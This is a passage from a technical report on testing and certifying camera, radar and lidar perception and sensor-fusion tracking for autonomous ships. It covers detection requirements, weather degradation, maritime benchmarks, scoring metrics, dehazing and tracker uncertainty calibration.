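The officer on a conventional ship has radar and AIS as well as eyes, so a camera system that matches unaided eyesight might still be worse than that officer, particularly in fog. The fair comparison is between the complete perception system and an officer with the usual instruments. This makes the experiment harder to run, because the researchers must find out when the officer became aware of each object from any source. In a simulator, they could ask the officer to report every object aloud, although people probably watch more carefully when they know someone is scoring them.

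*Investigation of Statutory and Class society Based Requirements for Electronic Lookout* (Bolbot, Owen and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 requirements for a system of cameras and software that takes over the visual part of a lookout's job. Bolbot and colleagues derived them from international conventions and the guidelines of classification societies. DNV's guidelines based the system's field of view on the rules for what an officer must be able to see from the bridge, but Bolbot and colleagues required a full 360 degrees, because officers walk about and step out onto the bridge wings. They concluded that equivalence to a rule can mislead unless one also considers what people actually do. Their requirements cover objects in distress, single failures and alerts when the system leaves its design conditions, but do not set an acceptable miss rate.

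A deeper difficulty with the yardstick is that software may fail on objects that no person would miss. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) tested learned lidar detectors in simulated scenes with small unmanned vessels. Most detectors did best on vessels 10 to 30 metres long and worst on those of 100 metres or more. A detector using data from a single vessel scored only 30.5 out of 100 on the largest ships. The lidar often measured only part of a long hull, so the software could not work out the ship's centre or extent. The score may therefore reflect badly placed ships more than missed ones, but misjudging where a large ship ends is also dangerous.

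Suppose an officer and a perception system each meet 900 large ships and 100 small boats. The officer misses ten small boats, while the system misses two small boats and eight large ships. Both miss 1 per cent of the vessels they meet. Few people would call the system equivalent to the officer, even though it is much safer for people in small boats, because a collision with a ferry could kill hundreds and the ferry's officers would expect a ship in plain view to have detected them.

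Tervo has since come to doubt the comparison. MarineLink quotes him as saying that people and automation are so different that "equivalent or better" loses its meaning, at least for a single function. That may go a little too far, because the comparison still works if the parties make it separately for each type of object and don't let a good result for one type offset a poor result for another. For objects that people almost never miss, such as a large ship in daylight, the permitted miss rate should be close to zero.

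### What standard test targets can and cannot show

Older sensor standards avoid most of these questions by specifying a physical object that the equipment must detect. *Ships and marine technology* (ISO 16273, 2020) covers night vision equipment on high-speed craft. Its test target is a black metal object whose visible part is 1.5 metres long and rises 0.5 metres above the water. Testers leave it in the sea for at least 24 hours, presumably so that it reaches the water's temperature and gives a thermal camera little contrast. The equipment must detect the target at 600 metres or more with a probability of at least 90 per cent, under starlight with no moon or clouds.

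The target represents hazards including small unlit boats, floating logs, oil drums, containers, ice and whales. Such a test is cheap to repeat and gives every manufacturer the same conditions. But 600 metres would be too short for the cargo ship, which would reach a drifting boat in 97 seconds, or in 53 seconds if the boat approached at 10 knots. A third edition of ISO's *Ships and marine technology* is now at the committee-draft stage.

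Radar standards use the same approach. IMO's *Performance Standards for Navigational Radar Equipment* (1971) required a radar to detect a 10-metre vessel at three nautical miles. IMO's 2004 standard set the distance for a 10-metre vessel without a radar reflector at 3.4 nautical miles for X-band radar and 3.0 for S-band. The radar must show the vessel in at least eight of ten sweeps, with a false alarm probability of one in 10,000. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2013) supplies the corresponding test methods.

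These distances apply only without rain or echoes from waves. The 2004 standard sets no minimum range for bad conditions. Instead, the manufacturer must state in the user manual how much performance falls in light and heavy rain, in two sea states and in combinations of these. Testers check the range of first detection against a benchmark target. A radar could therefore lose the wooden boat in a moderate sea and still comply, provided that the manual accurately states the drop in performance.

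In radar engineering, the false alarm figure usually applies to each small cell of the picture. If cells measure 40 metres by 2.5 degrees, which is the separation at which the radar must distinguish two objects, a picture out to 12 nautical miles contains about 80,000 of them. One false alarm per 10,000 cells then produces about eight on every sweep. Tracking removes most of these, but an Administration that copied the figure into a requirement for perception software would not know how many false objects the navigation system would receive per hour.

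In *Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements*, Jokela and Kauvo (2023) of VTT, a Finnish research institute, list 46 requirements for an electronic lookout and apply radar figures to cameras. They turn the radar standard's "eight of ten sweeps" into detecting each object 80 per cent of the time, and take their detection ranges from the same standard. A camera must therefore detect a 10-metre boat, 2 metres high, at 3.4 nautical miles. They also require at least 70 pixels per degree, a figure based on their own tests. At that resolution, the boat would be about 1.3 pixels high. A developer could use a much stronger zoom, but the minimum resolution is clearly too low for the required detection range.

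Jokela and Kauvo tested cameras at a pilot station near Helsinki and reported two detections in detail, both of passenger ships over 35,000 gross tonnage, at 19 and 20 km. The results suggest that cameras can detect large ships at the distances in the radar standard, but they provide no evidence about small boats. The researchers limit their requirements to daylight, clear weather and winds up to Beaufort 3, a gentle breeze, and describe them as a first step.

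A standard target works well for radar because the strength of an object's echo depends largely on a single quantity, its radar cross-section. The standard gives its 10-metre vessel a cross-section of 2.5 square metres in X-band, and a radar that detects one object with that cross-section will probably detect another under the same conditions. Learned camera detectors have no equivalent quantity. Two boats of the same size at the same distance can produce different results because one is blue, carries a fishing net, or lies in front of a wooded shore. A detector that finds a black metal plate every time may still miss an outrigger canoe because it never learned to recognise one.

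The developer can also train the software on the target. A few hundred pictures of the black plate would probably be enough for a neural network to pass, whereas a conventional radar cannot be trained to recognise its test buoy. A fixed target is still useful for checking the hardware, for instance whether a camera has enough resolution and contrast. To test the learned part, an assessor needs a varied set of real boats and backgrounds that the developer has not seen.

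### A specimen requirement

The following example combines the manoeuvre calculation with the lessons from the older standards. It applies to the cargo ship at speeds up to 12 knots. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any rule.

| Element | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Object | An open boat 5 to 7 metres long and no more than 1.5 metres high, of any colour and material, without AIS or a radar reflector, drifting or moving at up to 10 knots, seen from any angle |
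| Range | The boat appears in the object list at least 300 seconds before the vessels would meet: 3.4 km for a boat approaching at 10 knots, 1.9 km for a drifting boat |
| Accuracy | The reported position is within 2 degrees in bearing and 10 per cent in distance |
| Condition | Daylight, visibility of at least 3 nautical miles, waves up to 1.25 metres, no more than light rain, all sensors working |
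| Miss rate | No more than 5 per cent of encounters |
| False alarm rate | No more than one non-existent object per hour within 3.4 km |
| Confidence | 95 per cent that the true miss rate and the true false alarm rate are within these limits |

Each encounter counts once, however many camera images or radar sweeps it includes. Otherwise a boat that stays in view for ten minutes would add thousands of successes, while a boat the software never detects might hardly affect the total.

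The accuracy requirement prevents a false alarm, such as a wave a kilometre from the boat, from counting as a detection of the boat. The false alarm limit is just as necessary, because a developer could otherwise meet almost any limit on missed detections by lowering the detection threshold until the software reported every wave. The ship would then turn for no reason, or its operators would learn to ignore the alerts.

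The confidence level is a property of the test, not the software. At 95 per cent confidence, software whose true miss rate exceeds the limit has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing that part of the test by luck. The test must contain enough encounters to keep the chance that low.

The Submitter would need similar figures for night, heavy rain and the loss of a sensor, unless the ship enters a fallback state in those conditions. It would also need separate figures for large ships, swimmers and floating containers. The range for swimmers would have to come from a measured comparison with human lookouts, because the manoeuvre calculation does not provide a range for them.

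The 5 per cent limit is the hardest figure to defend, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable. If the ship meets 40 such boats a year on a collision course, the limit allows an average of two late detections a year. A late detection may not lead to a collision, because with 200 seconds left the ship may still be able to turn, or the people in the boat may get out of the way. An Administration could therefore add a stricter limit closer to the ship, such as a miss rate of 1 per cent at 150 seconds, but only if the turning data show that the ship can still avoid the boat in that time.

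## Testing detection by camera, radar and lidar in bad conditions

The specimen requirement sets limits on light, visibility and sea state. To justify or widen those limits, the developer has to measure how detection gets worse as light, weather and sea state change. Cameras, radar and lidar fail for different physical reasons, so conditions that stop one from detecting objects may hardly affect another.

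### Why cameras fail

Haze and fog scatter the light travelling from the boat to the camera and add a grey veil of scattered daylight. Liu and colleagues give the standard model:

g = f·t + A(1 − t)

Here f is the clear image, g is the hazy image, A is the brightness of the haze, and t is the share of the boat's light that reaches the camera. This share falls exponentially with distance d, so t = exp(−σd). In *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026) use σ = 3.912/V, where V is the visibility, the distance at which contrast drops to 2 per cent of its original value. That is roughly the lowest contrast the human eye can detect.

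When visibility is at the specimen's limit of 3 nautical miles (5.6 km), the drifting wooden boat keeps 27 per cent of its contrast at one nautical mile. A boat approaching at 10 knots, which the software must detect at 3.4 km, keeps 9 per cent at that distance. If the boat has a contrast of 30 per cent in clear air and the detector needs 10 per cent, the camera can detect it only within 1.6 km. The specimen's visibility limit is therefore too generous for this camera on its own.

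Near-infrared cameras can help in haze, because haze particles are small enough to scatter visible light more strongly than near-infrared light. Prasad, Prasath and colleagues (2017), in *Maritime situational awareness using adaptive multi-sensor management under hazy conditions*, photographed the same scene in Singapore with an ordinary camera and a near-infrared one when visibility was about 5 km. Some vessels were invisible in the ordinary image but recognisable in the near-infrared one. Fog droplets are much larger, so the advantage mostly disappears in fog.

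In darkness, less light reaches each pixel, so random noise makes up more of the signal. Jokela and Kauvo require at least 400 lux, roughly the light at sunset, which excludes night and much of dusk. Thermal cameras still work in the dark, but they usually have fewer pixels, and a boat at the same temperature as the water has little contrast in their images.

Glare can push pixels to their maximum value, and no later processing can recover a boat from a patch in which every pixel has the same value. In *MULTIAQUA*, Muhovič and Perš (2025) recorded data with several types of sensor on Slovenian waters and found that glare could hide even large objects almost entirely. Annotators had to check earlier frames or data from other sensors to find them.

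Spray on the camera window distorts the view until something clears the window. Jokela and Kauvo list a wiper as optional, which is hard to defend on a ship with nobody aboard to clean the window.

Ship motion most affects the zoom cameras needed to detect small boats. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a view of just under 4 degrees, a ship pitching at 2 degrees per second smears the image over about 10 pixels during a hundredth-of-a-second exposure, and the approaching boat is only about 12 pixels high at that zoom. A stabilised mount removes much of the smear, but the camera needs longer exposures as the light fades, so motion and dusk together degrade the image more than either does alone.

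### Why radar and lidar fail

A small wooden boat returns a weak radar echo, which can be hard to distinguish from the echoes of the waves around it. At one nautical mile, a radar beam one degree wide with a range resolution of 15 metres covers a patch of sea of about 485 square metres. If each square metre of a moderately rough sea contributes 0.0001 square metres of radar cross-section, the patch has a cross-section of about 0.05 square metres. A boat with a cross-section of 0.5 square metres returns about ten times as much, but that margin may not be enough for reliable detection.

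But the detection threshold must be well above the average wave echo, because individual echoes vary. In the simplest statistical model, limiting false alarms to one per 10,000 patches of sea requires a threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.2, times the average. This corresponds to a radar cross-section of 0.45 square metres, which the boat barely exceeds. In a sea that reflects five times as strongly, the threshold rises to 2.2 square metres and the radar usually fails to detect the boat. Real radars improve on this by averaging several echoes, but real waves also produce stronger spikes than those in the model.

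Rain produces its own radar echoes and weakens echoes from objects beyond it. Raindrops reflect X-band radar (wavelength about 3 centimetres) roughly a hundred times as strongly as S-band (10 centimetres). But small objects are harder to detect in S-band. In the radar standards that Jokela and Kauvo cite, a one-metre-high channel marker has a radar cross-section of 1.0 square metre in X-band but only 0.1 in S-band, and the expected detection range falls from 2 nautical miles to 1.

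To measure these effects, a developer can put a satellite-navigation receiver on a target boat and record the raw radar echoes while measuring the waves and rain. Replaying the recording at different detection thresholds shows how many more targets the radar misses as false alarms are reduced. The recording should include the boat at several distances and in several directions relative to the wind, because waves usually return stronger echoes when the radar points upwind.

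Lidar has a short range, so its tests matter mainly for berthing and slow manoeuvres. Calm water reflects most of the laser light away from the ship, so a return from the water area suggests an obstacle, but breaking waves and spray also produce returns. Widely spaced beams can miss obstacles. The 16-beam lidar that Muhovič and Perš used has beams 2 degrees apart, which is 3.5 metres at a range of 100 metres, so a boat 1.5 metres high can fit between two of them.

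Fog weakens a lidar pulse on its way to an object and again on its way back. When visibility is one kilometre, an echo from 150 metres away loses about 69 per cent of its strength, and when visibility is 200 metres, it loses more than 99 per cent. A lidar test should therefore count the returns from each boat at each distance, as well as the false returns from waves and fog.

### How an average hides a failure

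The next table shows the misses in an imaginary trial of 1,000 encounters.

| Object | Daylight | Dusk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ships | 0 of 600 (0%) | 2 of 150 (1.3%) | 2 of 750 (0.3%) |
| Small boats | 6 of 220 (2.7%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 250 (7.2%) |
| All | 6 of 820 (0.7%) | 14 of 180 (7.8%) | **20 of 1,000 (2%)** |

The software misses two in five small boats at dusk, although its overall miss rate is only 2 per cent. Splitting the results by light alone gives a worst figure of 7.8 per cent, and splitting them by size alone gives 7.2 per cent. The much higher rate appears only when light and size are combined, so a regulator who receives separate charts for weather, light and object size could easily overlook it.

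The miss rate should also be reported at several distances. Otherwise, a boat that the software detects at 1.5 km instead of 1.9 km counts as a miss, just like a boat that it never detects, even though these are very different failures.

Three object sizes, four light levels, four visibility levels and three sea states make 144 combinations, not counting spray or glare. No developer will encounter enough real boats in all of them, which is why artificial bad weather is attractive for testing.

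### Adding bad weather to clear images

A developer can apply the haze formula to clear images at increasing strengths and run the detector on each version. The original labels still apply because the boats have not moved. Similar formulas darken an image and add noise, or overlay streaks of rain. *AegisBench* (2026) credits ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, with establishing the practice of testing with a fixed set of corruptions at graded strengths.

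*AegisBench* tested software that detects people in aerial images. Three detectors lost at most 11 per cent of their recall (the share of real objects that they found) in synthetic rain, but all of it in low light. Good results in rain are therefore not evidence that a detector will work at dusk. Tests on boats on water may give different results.

Tests should also cover several levels of severity for each condition. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector's mean average precision fell by 96 per cent between clear air and the heaviest fog, and most of the loss occurred at low to moderate fog levels. Testing only in clear air and dense fog would not have shown where the drop occurred, which a developer needs to know to choose the visibility limit of the ODD. Training with synthetic fog improved detection at every fog level,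 but the detector still failed in the heaviest fog. The training also lowered the clear-sky score by 9.1 per cent, so an Administration should ask for the clear-weather tests to be repeated after such training.

Fog tends to make detectors miss real objects rather than report false ones. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) found that recall (the share of real objects detected) fell much faster than precision (the share of reported objects that are real). Missed objects are more dangerous for a ship because a detector that misses everything in fog gives the same output as one viewing an empty sea.

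Synthetic weather has several weaknesses as evidence. Pouladi and colleagues used fog strengths from 0.4 to 3.6, but their software estimated only relative distances within each image, so a pass at strength 1.6 cannot be converted into a visibility limit in metres. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating ship scenes at visibilities from 300 to 4,000 metres. A fog filter that covers the whole image evenly is worse than either method, because real fog hides distant boats more than near ones. Adding rain streaks to an image also leaves out the drops on the camera window and the rougher sea that often comes with rain.

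Generative models produce more natural images but can change what is in them. *MariData* (2026) describes a model that turns daytime sea images into foggy and sunset versions. The model sometimes added streaks of coastal light to open water. At dusk a light may be the only visible sign of a vessel, so someone has to check such images before they count as test evidence.

If a developer trains and tests a network with the same fog formula, the network may pass only because it has learned the formula. Synthetic weather is best used to find roughly where detection starts to fail, so that developers can then collect real recordings on both sides of that point.

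### Waters and vessels missing from the training data

A test of how well detection works in unfamiliar surroundings must include some that were not in the training data. In *LaRS*, Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023) trained the same network on different image collections and tested each version on their own varied set from lakes, rivers and seas. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. The network scored 73.4 when trained on their own images, 40.2 when trained on an older collection from the sea, and 39.5 when trained on one from rivers. The best combination of older collections reached 60.6.

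The sea-trained network found 69.9 per cent of the obstacles, compared with 80.4 per cent after training on the varied set, but its precision fell from 67.6 to 28.2 per cent. Most of the obstacles it reported in unfamiliar waters did not exist, so a test that counted only missed obstacles would have understated the problem. Some of the drop may also come from the smaller number of training images.

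The way the developer divides the data matters as much as the amount. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a random division puts almost the same picture in both the training and test sets. Žust and colleagues kept all frames from one sequence in the same set. Muhovič and Perš took their daytime validation images from the same recordings as the training images, which probably inflates daytime scores, but they also provide stricter divisions. One uses river images for training and lake and coastal images for testing, and another keeps all saltwater images for testing.

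The same approach works for vessel types. A developer could remove every outrigger canoe from the training data, train a trial version and count how many canoes it still detects. The result applies only to the trial version, but it is probably the best available estimate of how well the approved software will detect a type of boat that nobody thought to include.

The developer should also count its training images for each combination of location, vessel type, light, weather and distance. A combination with no images is a reason to collect more data or narrow the ODD. The LaRS dataset includes neglected scenes found in online videos, such as polar kayaking and boat rides in the rain, and images on which an existing detector had failed. Choosing images this way is a good way to improve training data, but it also makes the test images harder than ordinary traffic, so a LaRS score is not an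 estimate of the miss rate on a real route.

### What the public benchmarks cover

The annual MaCVi workshop is the field's main competition. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports results on LaRS, MULTIAQUA and a set of thermal images. In the table, "panoptic quality" measures how well a system finds and classifies objects and matches their outlines.

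| Dataset | Size | Conditions | Score in 2026 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaRS | 4,006 labelled images | Lakes, rivers and seas, with night, rain, fog, reflections and dirty lenses | Best panoptic quality 57.3 out of 100, but 43.0 for movable obstacles | Measured distance and visibility; radar and lidar |
| MULTIAQUA | 3,293 frames from six recordings | Sun, cloud and sunset, plus one night on a river | Winner's overlap score for movable obstacles: 78.8 by day, 35.4 at night | Rain, snow, fog and open ocean |
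| MaCVi thermal set | 1,258 images | German, British and Dutch waters, 2023–2025 | Best average precision 0.49 out of 1 | Swimmers and debris as separate classes |

The MULTIAQUA results show that a daytime score can be a poor guide to performance at night. The organisers' reference system scored 70.1 by day and 37.0 at night, while the runner-up scored 70.3 by day and 7.4 at night. All the night images come from a single recording, so the exact figures may not carry over to other waters, but such a large gap is hard to dismiss. These systems combined colour, thermal and lidar data, so extra sensors alone were not enough to make them robust.

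Small objects remain difficult to detect. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025) reported progress on very small objects and in low light but still listed many tiny objects as an open problem. In 2026, detection rates on LaRS were again lowest in the smallest size group, which also contained the most objects.

Competition entries can also be impractical on a ship. The winning thermal entry combined six models and took two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor. In that time, the cargo ship would travel at least 740 metres. The entry's developer also used the unlabelled test images in training, so its score is not evidence of how well it would work on new images. A separate contest for small onboard computers is more realistic. Its winner processed 66.5 images per second and found 69.7 per cent of movable obstacles on LaRS.

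In LaRS, Žust and colleagues found that detectors did worst in rain, with dirty lenses and among plants or debris, but comparatively well in fog. People labelled the images by eye, so a boat that the fog hid from them could not count as a miss, which makes the fog result less reassuring than it looks. A fair fog test needs independent ground truth, such as a position receiver on the target boat.

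Larger datasets exist, but they do not necessarily cover more object classes or conditions. WUTDet has more than 100,000 images but only one object class, ships. PoLaRIS has about 360,000 frames from cameras, thermal cameras, lidar and radar, but only two object classes. Liu and colleagues conclude that most public maritime datasets contain mainly clear-weather images and that few record visibility. Of the 19 datasets they compare, five include radar and two include lidar.

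Camera height is another limitation of these images, many of which come from small craft with cameras close to the water. A nearby boat often rises above the horizon in such images, but from a camera 10 metres up, a boat 1.5 metres high appears entirely below the horizon, against the waves. A cargo-ship developer therefore needs its own images, even for clear weather.

### Why the usual scores measure collision risk badly

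Most detection scores are based on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The scorer divides their shared area by the total area they cover, and counts a detection as correct if the result exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Average precision then summarises precision and recall over all confidence levels, and mean average precision averages it over object classes. Many benchmarks also average over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

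The overlap rule is far too strict for distant objects. In the MaCVi thermal set, the median navigational object, a class separate from vessels, is about 8 pixels wide and 19 high. A box of the right size placed 3 pixels to one side has an overlap of 0.45, so it counts as both a miss and a false alarm. With the 60-degree camera used earlier, that shift is a bearing error of less than a tenth of a degree, which makes no difference to navigation. The winning thermal entry scored 0.49 averaged over the ten thresholds but 0.83 at a threshold of 0.5, so much of its apparent weakness came from inaccurate box edges.

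For a large ship nearby, the same rule can be too lenient. A box around the rear 60 per cent of a 200-metre ferry has an overlap of 0.6 and counts as correct, although the bow is 80 metres outside it.

Scores that count pixels have a different fault. They can stay high even when a network misses obstacles, because water and sky fill most of the picture. The best network in the original LaRS tests had an average pixel overlap of 97.2 per cent and still missed about one movable obstacle in five. Žust and colleagues also point out that a network that mislabels a few small patches of water as obstacles could stop a vessel repeatedly, while its panoptic score would barely fall.

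All of these scores treat images separately. Suppose ten boats each stay in view for 100 images and the detector makes 800 of the 1,000 possible detections. It may have missed each boat in every fifth image, leaving gaps a tracker can fill, or it may have missed two boats completely. Recall is 80 per cent either way. Jokela and Kauvo require each object to be detected 80 per cent of the time, which at least rules out the second case.

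MODS, a 2021 benchmark of sea images, introduced a scoring method closer to what navigation requires, and LaRS uses it too. An obstacle counts as detected if the software marks more than 70 per cent of its pixels as an obstacle, whatever type it assigns. Each separate patch of water wrongly marked as an obstacle counts as a false alarm. This method is better for comparing camera detectors during development, but it scores each image separately and does not account for distance.

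For certification, the developer should fix the confidence threshold at the value the ship will use and count misses and false alarms as the specimen requirement does. The distance at which the software has detected 95 per cent of the boats is more useful than the average distance of first detection, because a few very early detections can raise the average.

### Whether dehazing helps

Image restoration tries to undo the damage before detection. For haze, it estimates the veil and reverses the formula:

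f = (g − A(1 − t)) / t

Dividing by the transmission t restores contrast but magnifies noise by the same factor. For the approaching boat at 3.4 km in 3-mile visibility, t is 0.09, so the noise becomes about 11 times larger. If the boat's remaining contrast is weaker than the noise, restoration cannot recover the boat. A neural network may still produce a sharp picture by filling in whatever its training makes likely, which at sea is usually empty water.

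The usual measures of dehazing quality compare the restored image with a clear original, pixel by pixel or by local structure. Feng and colleagues argue that these measures do not show how far away a camera can detect a ship. They first measure a detector's mean average precision at known visibilities, then find the visibility that matches its score on restored images. For example, if a detector scores 0.40 at 1,000 metres of visibility and 0.60 at 2,000 metres, and dehazing raises the first score to 0.50, the restored images count as having 1,500 metres of visibility.

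This is better than judging appearance, but Feng and colleagues go too far when they suggest that such gains could allow authorities to relax navigation restrictions. An average score can rise because large ships become clearer, even if small boats stay hidden. Their calibration also comes from simulated scenes.

Whether image restoration improves detection depends largely on the detector's training. Pouladi and colleagues tested this on drone videos, using a tracking score in which 1 is perfect. On one video, moderately dense fog cut the score of a small detector trained only on clear images from 1.00 to 0.27, and restoration raised it to 0.99. In the heaviest fog, restoration raised the score only from 0 to 0.28.

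Detectors already trained on foggy images gained much less from restoration overall, and some got worse. In the heaviest fog on the same video, restoration raised the score of one such detector from 0.57 to 0.66 but lowered that of a slightly larger one from 0.58 to 0.11. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of methods for aerial and satellite images, likewise found that weaker methods lowered average precision by 3 to 8 points.

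Training the detector on fog is the better first step. Image restoration is optional and needs its own evidence. An Administration should treat it as part of the perception software and ask for miss rates with it on and off, reported separately for small boats and for real fog. Before-and-after pictures alone don't show whether the detector misses fewer vessels.

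## Testing the fusion of sensors into tracks

Even when a camera and a radar both detect the wooden boat regularly, the boat can be missing from the object list because the software attached the detections to another vessel. It can also appear in the list twice. Tests of single sensors do not reveal these errors, so the developer also has to test the tracker, the software that joins detections into tracks, with every sensor working and then with some of them failing.

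### One fusion cycle

Each time a sensor delivers new data, a typical tracker predicts where each tracked object should be, matches the new detections to the tracks, updates the matched tracks, confirms new tracks and deletes old ones. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) describes this cycle for road vehicles, and trackers on ships work similarly.

For the prediction, the tracker usually assumes that the object has kept its speed and course since the last update. In one dimension, such as the distance to the boat, this means:

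x′ = x + v·Δt

P′ = P + Q

x is the last estimate of the distance, v is the rate at which the distance changes, and Δt is the time since the last update. P is the variance of the last estimate, and Q is an allowance for changes of speed or course. The prediction x′ is therefore less certain than x.

Next comes matching, for which many trackers use a gate and the Hungarian algorithm, as NavEYE does. A Kalman filter then corrects each matched track by weighting the prediction and the detection according to their variances:

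K = P′ / (P′ + R)

x_new = x′ + K·(z − x′)

P_new = (1 − K)·P′

Suppose the tracker predicts that a boat is 1,850 metres away, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and the radar measures its distance z as 1,880 metres, with a standard deviation of 40 metres (variance R = 1,600). The Kalman gain K, the weight given to the measurement, is then 400 / (400 + 1,600) = 0.2. The new estimate is 1,856 metres, and its standard deviation falls to about 18 metres.

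A detection that matches no track could be a new boat or a wave, so a tracker may require detections on three of five radar sweeps before it confirms a new track. A vessel that the radar detects on nine sweeps in ten has a 99 per cent chance of passing this test in any five sweeps. A wooden boat whose echo appears on one sweep in three has a 21 per cent chance.

Trackers also tend to delete weak targets sooner. If the tracker deletes a track after five misses in a row, the boat's track lasts about 20 sweeps on average, or 50 seconds for a radar that turns once every 2.5 seconds. Waiting for more misses would keep the boat's track for longer, but would also keep more false tracks caused by waves.

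If the tracker wrongly matches the boat's track to the echo of a nearby buoy, z is a measurement of the buoy, and the update pulls the track towards the buoy. The formula for the new variance does not contain z, so the stated uncertainty shrinks by the same amount whether the match is right or wrong.

Clock errors also affect z, because the tracker compares a detection with a prediction for the wrong moment. If the cargo ship is turning at one degree per second and a camera's clock is one second off, the bearing is wrong by one degree, so a boat one nautical mile away appears 32 metres to one side of its true position. The same clock error matters much less on a steady course. The Norwegian thesis *Maritime Target Tracking with Exteroceptive Sensors and Target-Provided Information* treats timing errors as a practical problem, along with false alarms from the wakes of other vessels.

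A camera misaligned by one degree causes a constant 32-metre error. The Kalman filter is designed for measurement errors that vary randomly around zero, so its estimated uncertainty shrinks with each detection while the actual error stays the same. If the radar is correctly aligned, the two sensors may also produce two tracks for one boat.

### Measuring a tracker

The longer a tracker takes to confirm a track, the less warning the ship gets. A boat closing at 22 knots comes 340 metres nearer during a 30-second confirmation. The specimen requirement already covers this delay, because it counts the boat only after it appears in the object list.

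A tester should also count false tracks per hour, broken tracks and identity switches. A track breaks when it ends and a new one starts for the same object. An identity switch occurs when a track jumps from one object to another. Both can look harmless on a screen that shows only positions, but the new track has to estimate speed and course from scratch. If that takes three minutes, the limit in the radar standard, and the track breaks 200 seconds before the vessels would meet, the navigation system has only 20 seconds left once its prediction is reliable again.

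Researchers often combine several of these errors into one distance called GOSPA, short for generalised optimal sub-pattern assignment. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, define it by pairing each real object with at most one track. In its commonly used squared form:

GOSPA = √[ sum of squared position errors + (c²/2) × (missed objects + false tracks) ]

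The tester chooses the cut-off distance c, and a track further than c from the object counts as one missed object and one false track. An older measure, OSPA, divides by the number of objects, so one false track in an empty sea scores the same as ten. GOSPA avoids this problem.

If the cut-off is 30 metres and the software tracks two ships with errors of 10 metres each but misses the wooden boat, the GOSPA score is √(100 + 100 + 450), or 25.5 metres. The score would be almost the same if the software had tracked the boat with an error of 21 metres. At a distance of one mile, an error of 21 metres hardly matters, whereas missing the boat could kill the people in it. GOSPA also gives a missed object the same penalty as a false track, whatever the object is and however close it is.

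A GOSPA cut-off that is too small can count acceptable tracks as misses. The specimen requirement allows a distance error of 10 per cent, or 340 metres for a boat at 3.4 km, but a 30-metre cut-off would score a track with that error as a miss. GOSPA is useful for comparing versions of a tracker during development, but for approval the developer should report its three parts separately, by type of object and distance.

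### Whether the stated uncertainty is right

The accuracy estimate that Murray and colleagues want attached to each object is useful only if it is correct. The standard check is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), which divides the squared error by the variance that the tracker states. For a position, if the errors east and north are unrelated:

NEES = (error east)² / (stated variance east) + (error north)² / (stated variance north)

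If the tracker's variances are right, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) averages 2, the number of quantities estimated. A higher average means the variances are too small for the actual errors, and a lower one means they are too large.

Suppose a tracker gives the wooden boat's position with a standard deviation of 10 metres in each direction. A satellite-navigation receiver on the boat supplies the ground truth, and the tester takes one measurement from each of five separate encounters.

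| Encounter | Error east | Error north | NEES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 10 m | 5.0 |
| 2 | −15 m | 20 m | 6.25 |
| 3 | 30 m | −10 m | 10.0 |
| 4 | 10 m | 25 m | 7.25 |
| 5 | −25 m | −5 m | 6.5 |
| Average | | | **7.0** |

Chance alone could move the average away from 2. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) uses the chi-squared distribution to set limits on this variation. For five encounters and two quantities, the average should fall between 0.65 and 4.1 in 95 per cent of tests, so 7.0 is clear evidence of overconfidence. The real variance is about 7/2 = 3.5 times the stated one, so the standard deviation should be about 19 metres. With 100 encounters, the limits narrow to 1.63 and 2.41. Measurements taken a second apart in one encounter contain nearly the same error, so they do not count as separate evidence.

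Overconfidence can also make the tracker lose the boat. A gate at three standard deviations should reject about 1 per cent of position detections of the boat. If the variance used for the gate is also 3.5 times too small, the gate rejects about 28 per cent of them. The tracker then counts misses even though the sensor has detected the boat, and it may start a second track from the rejected detections.

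A single wrong setting can make a tracker overconfident. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a range formula meant for ordinary radar would have made a drone tracker trust its distance measurements too much, by a factor of two. Osterburg and colleagues found severe overconfidence in standard trackers on road data, where the average NEES should have been 9. It was 20.4 when they tuned one version's allowance for motion but kept the measurement variances at values calculated from real errors. It rose to 2,092 when they tuned both to maximise the tracking score, yet that score was slightly higher, at 73.8 out of 100 compared with 73.5. A good tracking score is therefore not evidence that a tracker's stated uncertainties are right.

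Average NEES (normalised estimation error squared) can also hide errors. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) notes that NEES penalises overconfidence and excessive caution unequally. If NEES averages 0.5 for large ships and 3.5 for an equal number of small boats, the overall average is exactly 2, the expected value for a two-dimensional state. Yet the tracker overstates its uncertainty for the ships and understates it for the boats.

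NEES needs ground truth, which the ship will not have for most of the vessels it meets. A related test, the normalised innovation squared, compares each detection with the tracker's own prediction, so it works on any traffic. It reveals some faults, but not a constant one-degree misalignment in a camera that is the track's only source, because the prediction then contains the same error as the detection and the two agree.

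### Why two sensors are worth less than they seem

Multiplying the miss rates of a camera and a radar gives their joint miss rate only if their misses are independent. Rain makes the misses dependent because it can degrade both sensors at once. A developer whose camera and radar each miss 5 per cent of boats therefore can't assume that both sensors will miss the same boat only 0.25 per cent of the time.

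Suppose it rains 5 per cent of the time and each sensor misses half the boats in rain. To have an overall miss rate of 5 per cent, each must miss 2.6 per cent in dry weather:

(5% − 5% × 50%) / 95% = 2.6%

Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the joint miss rate is:

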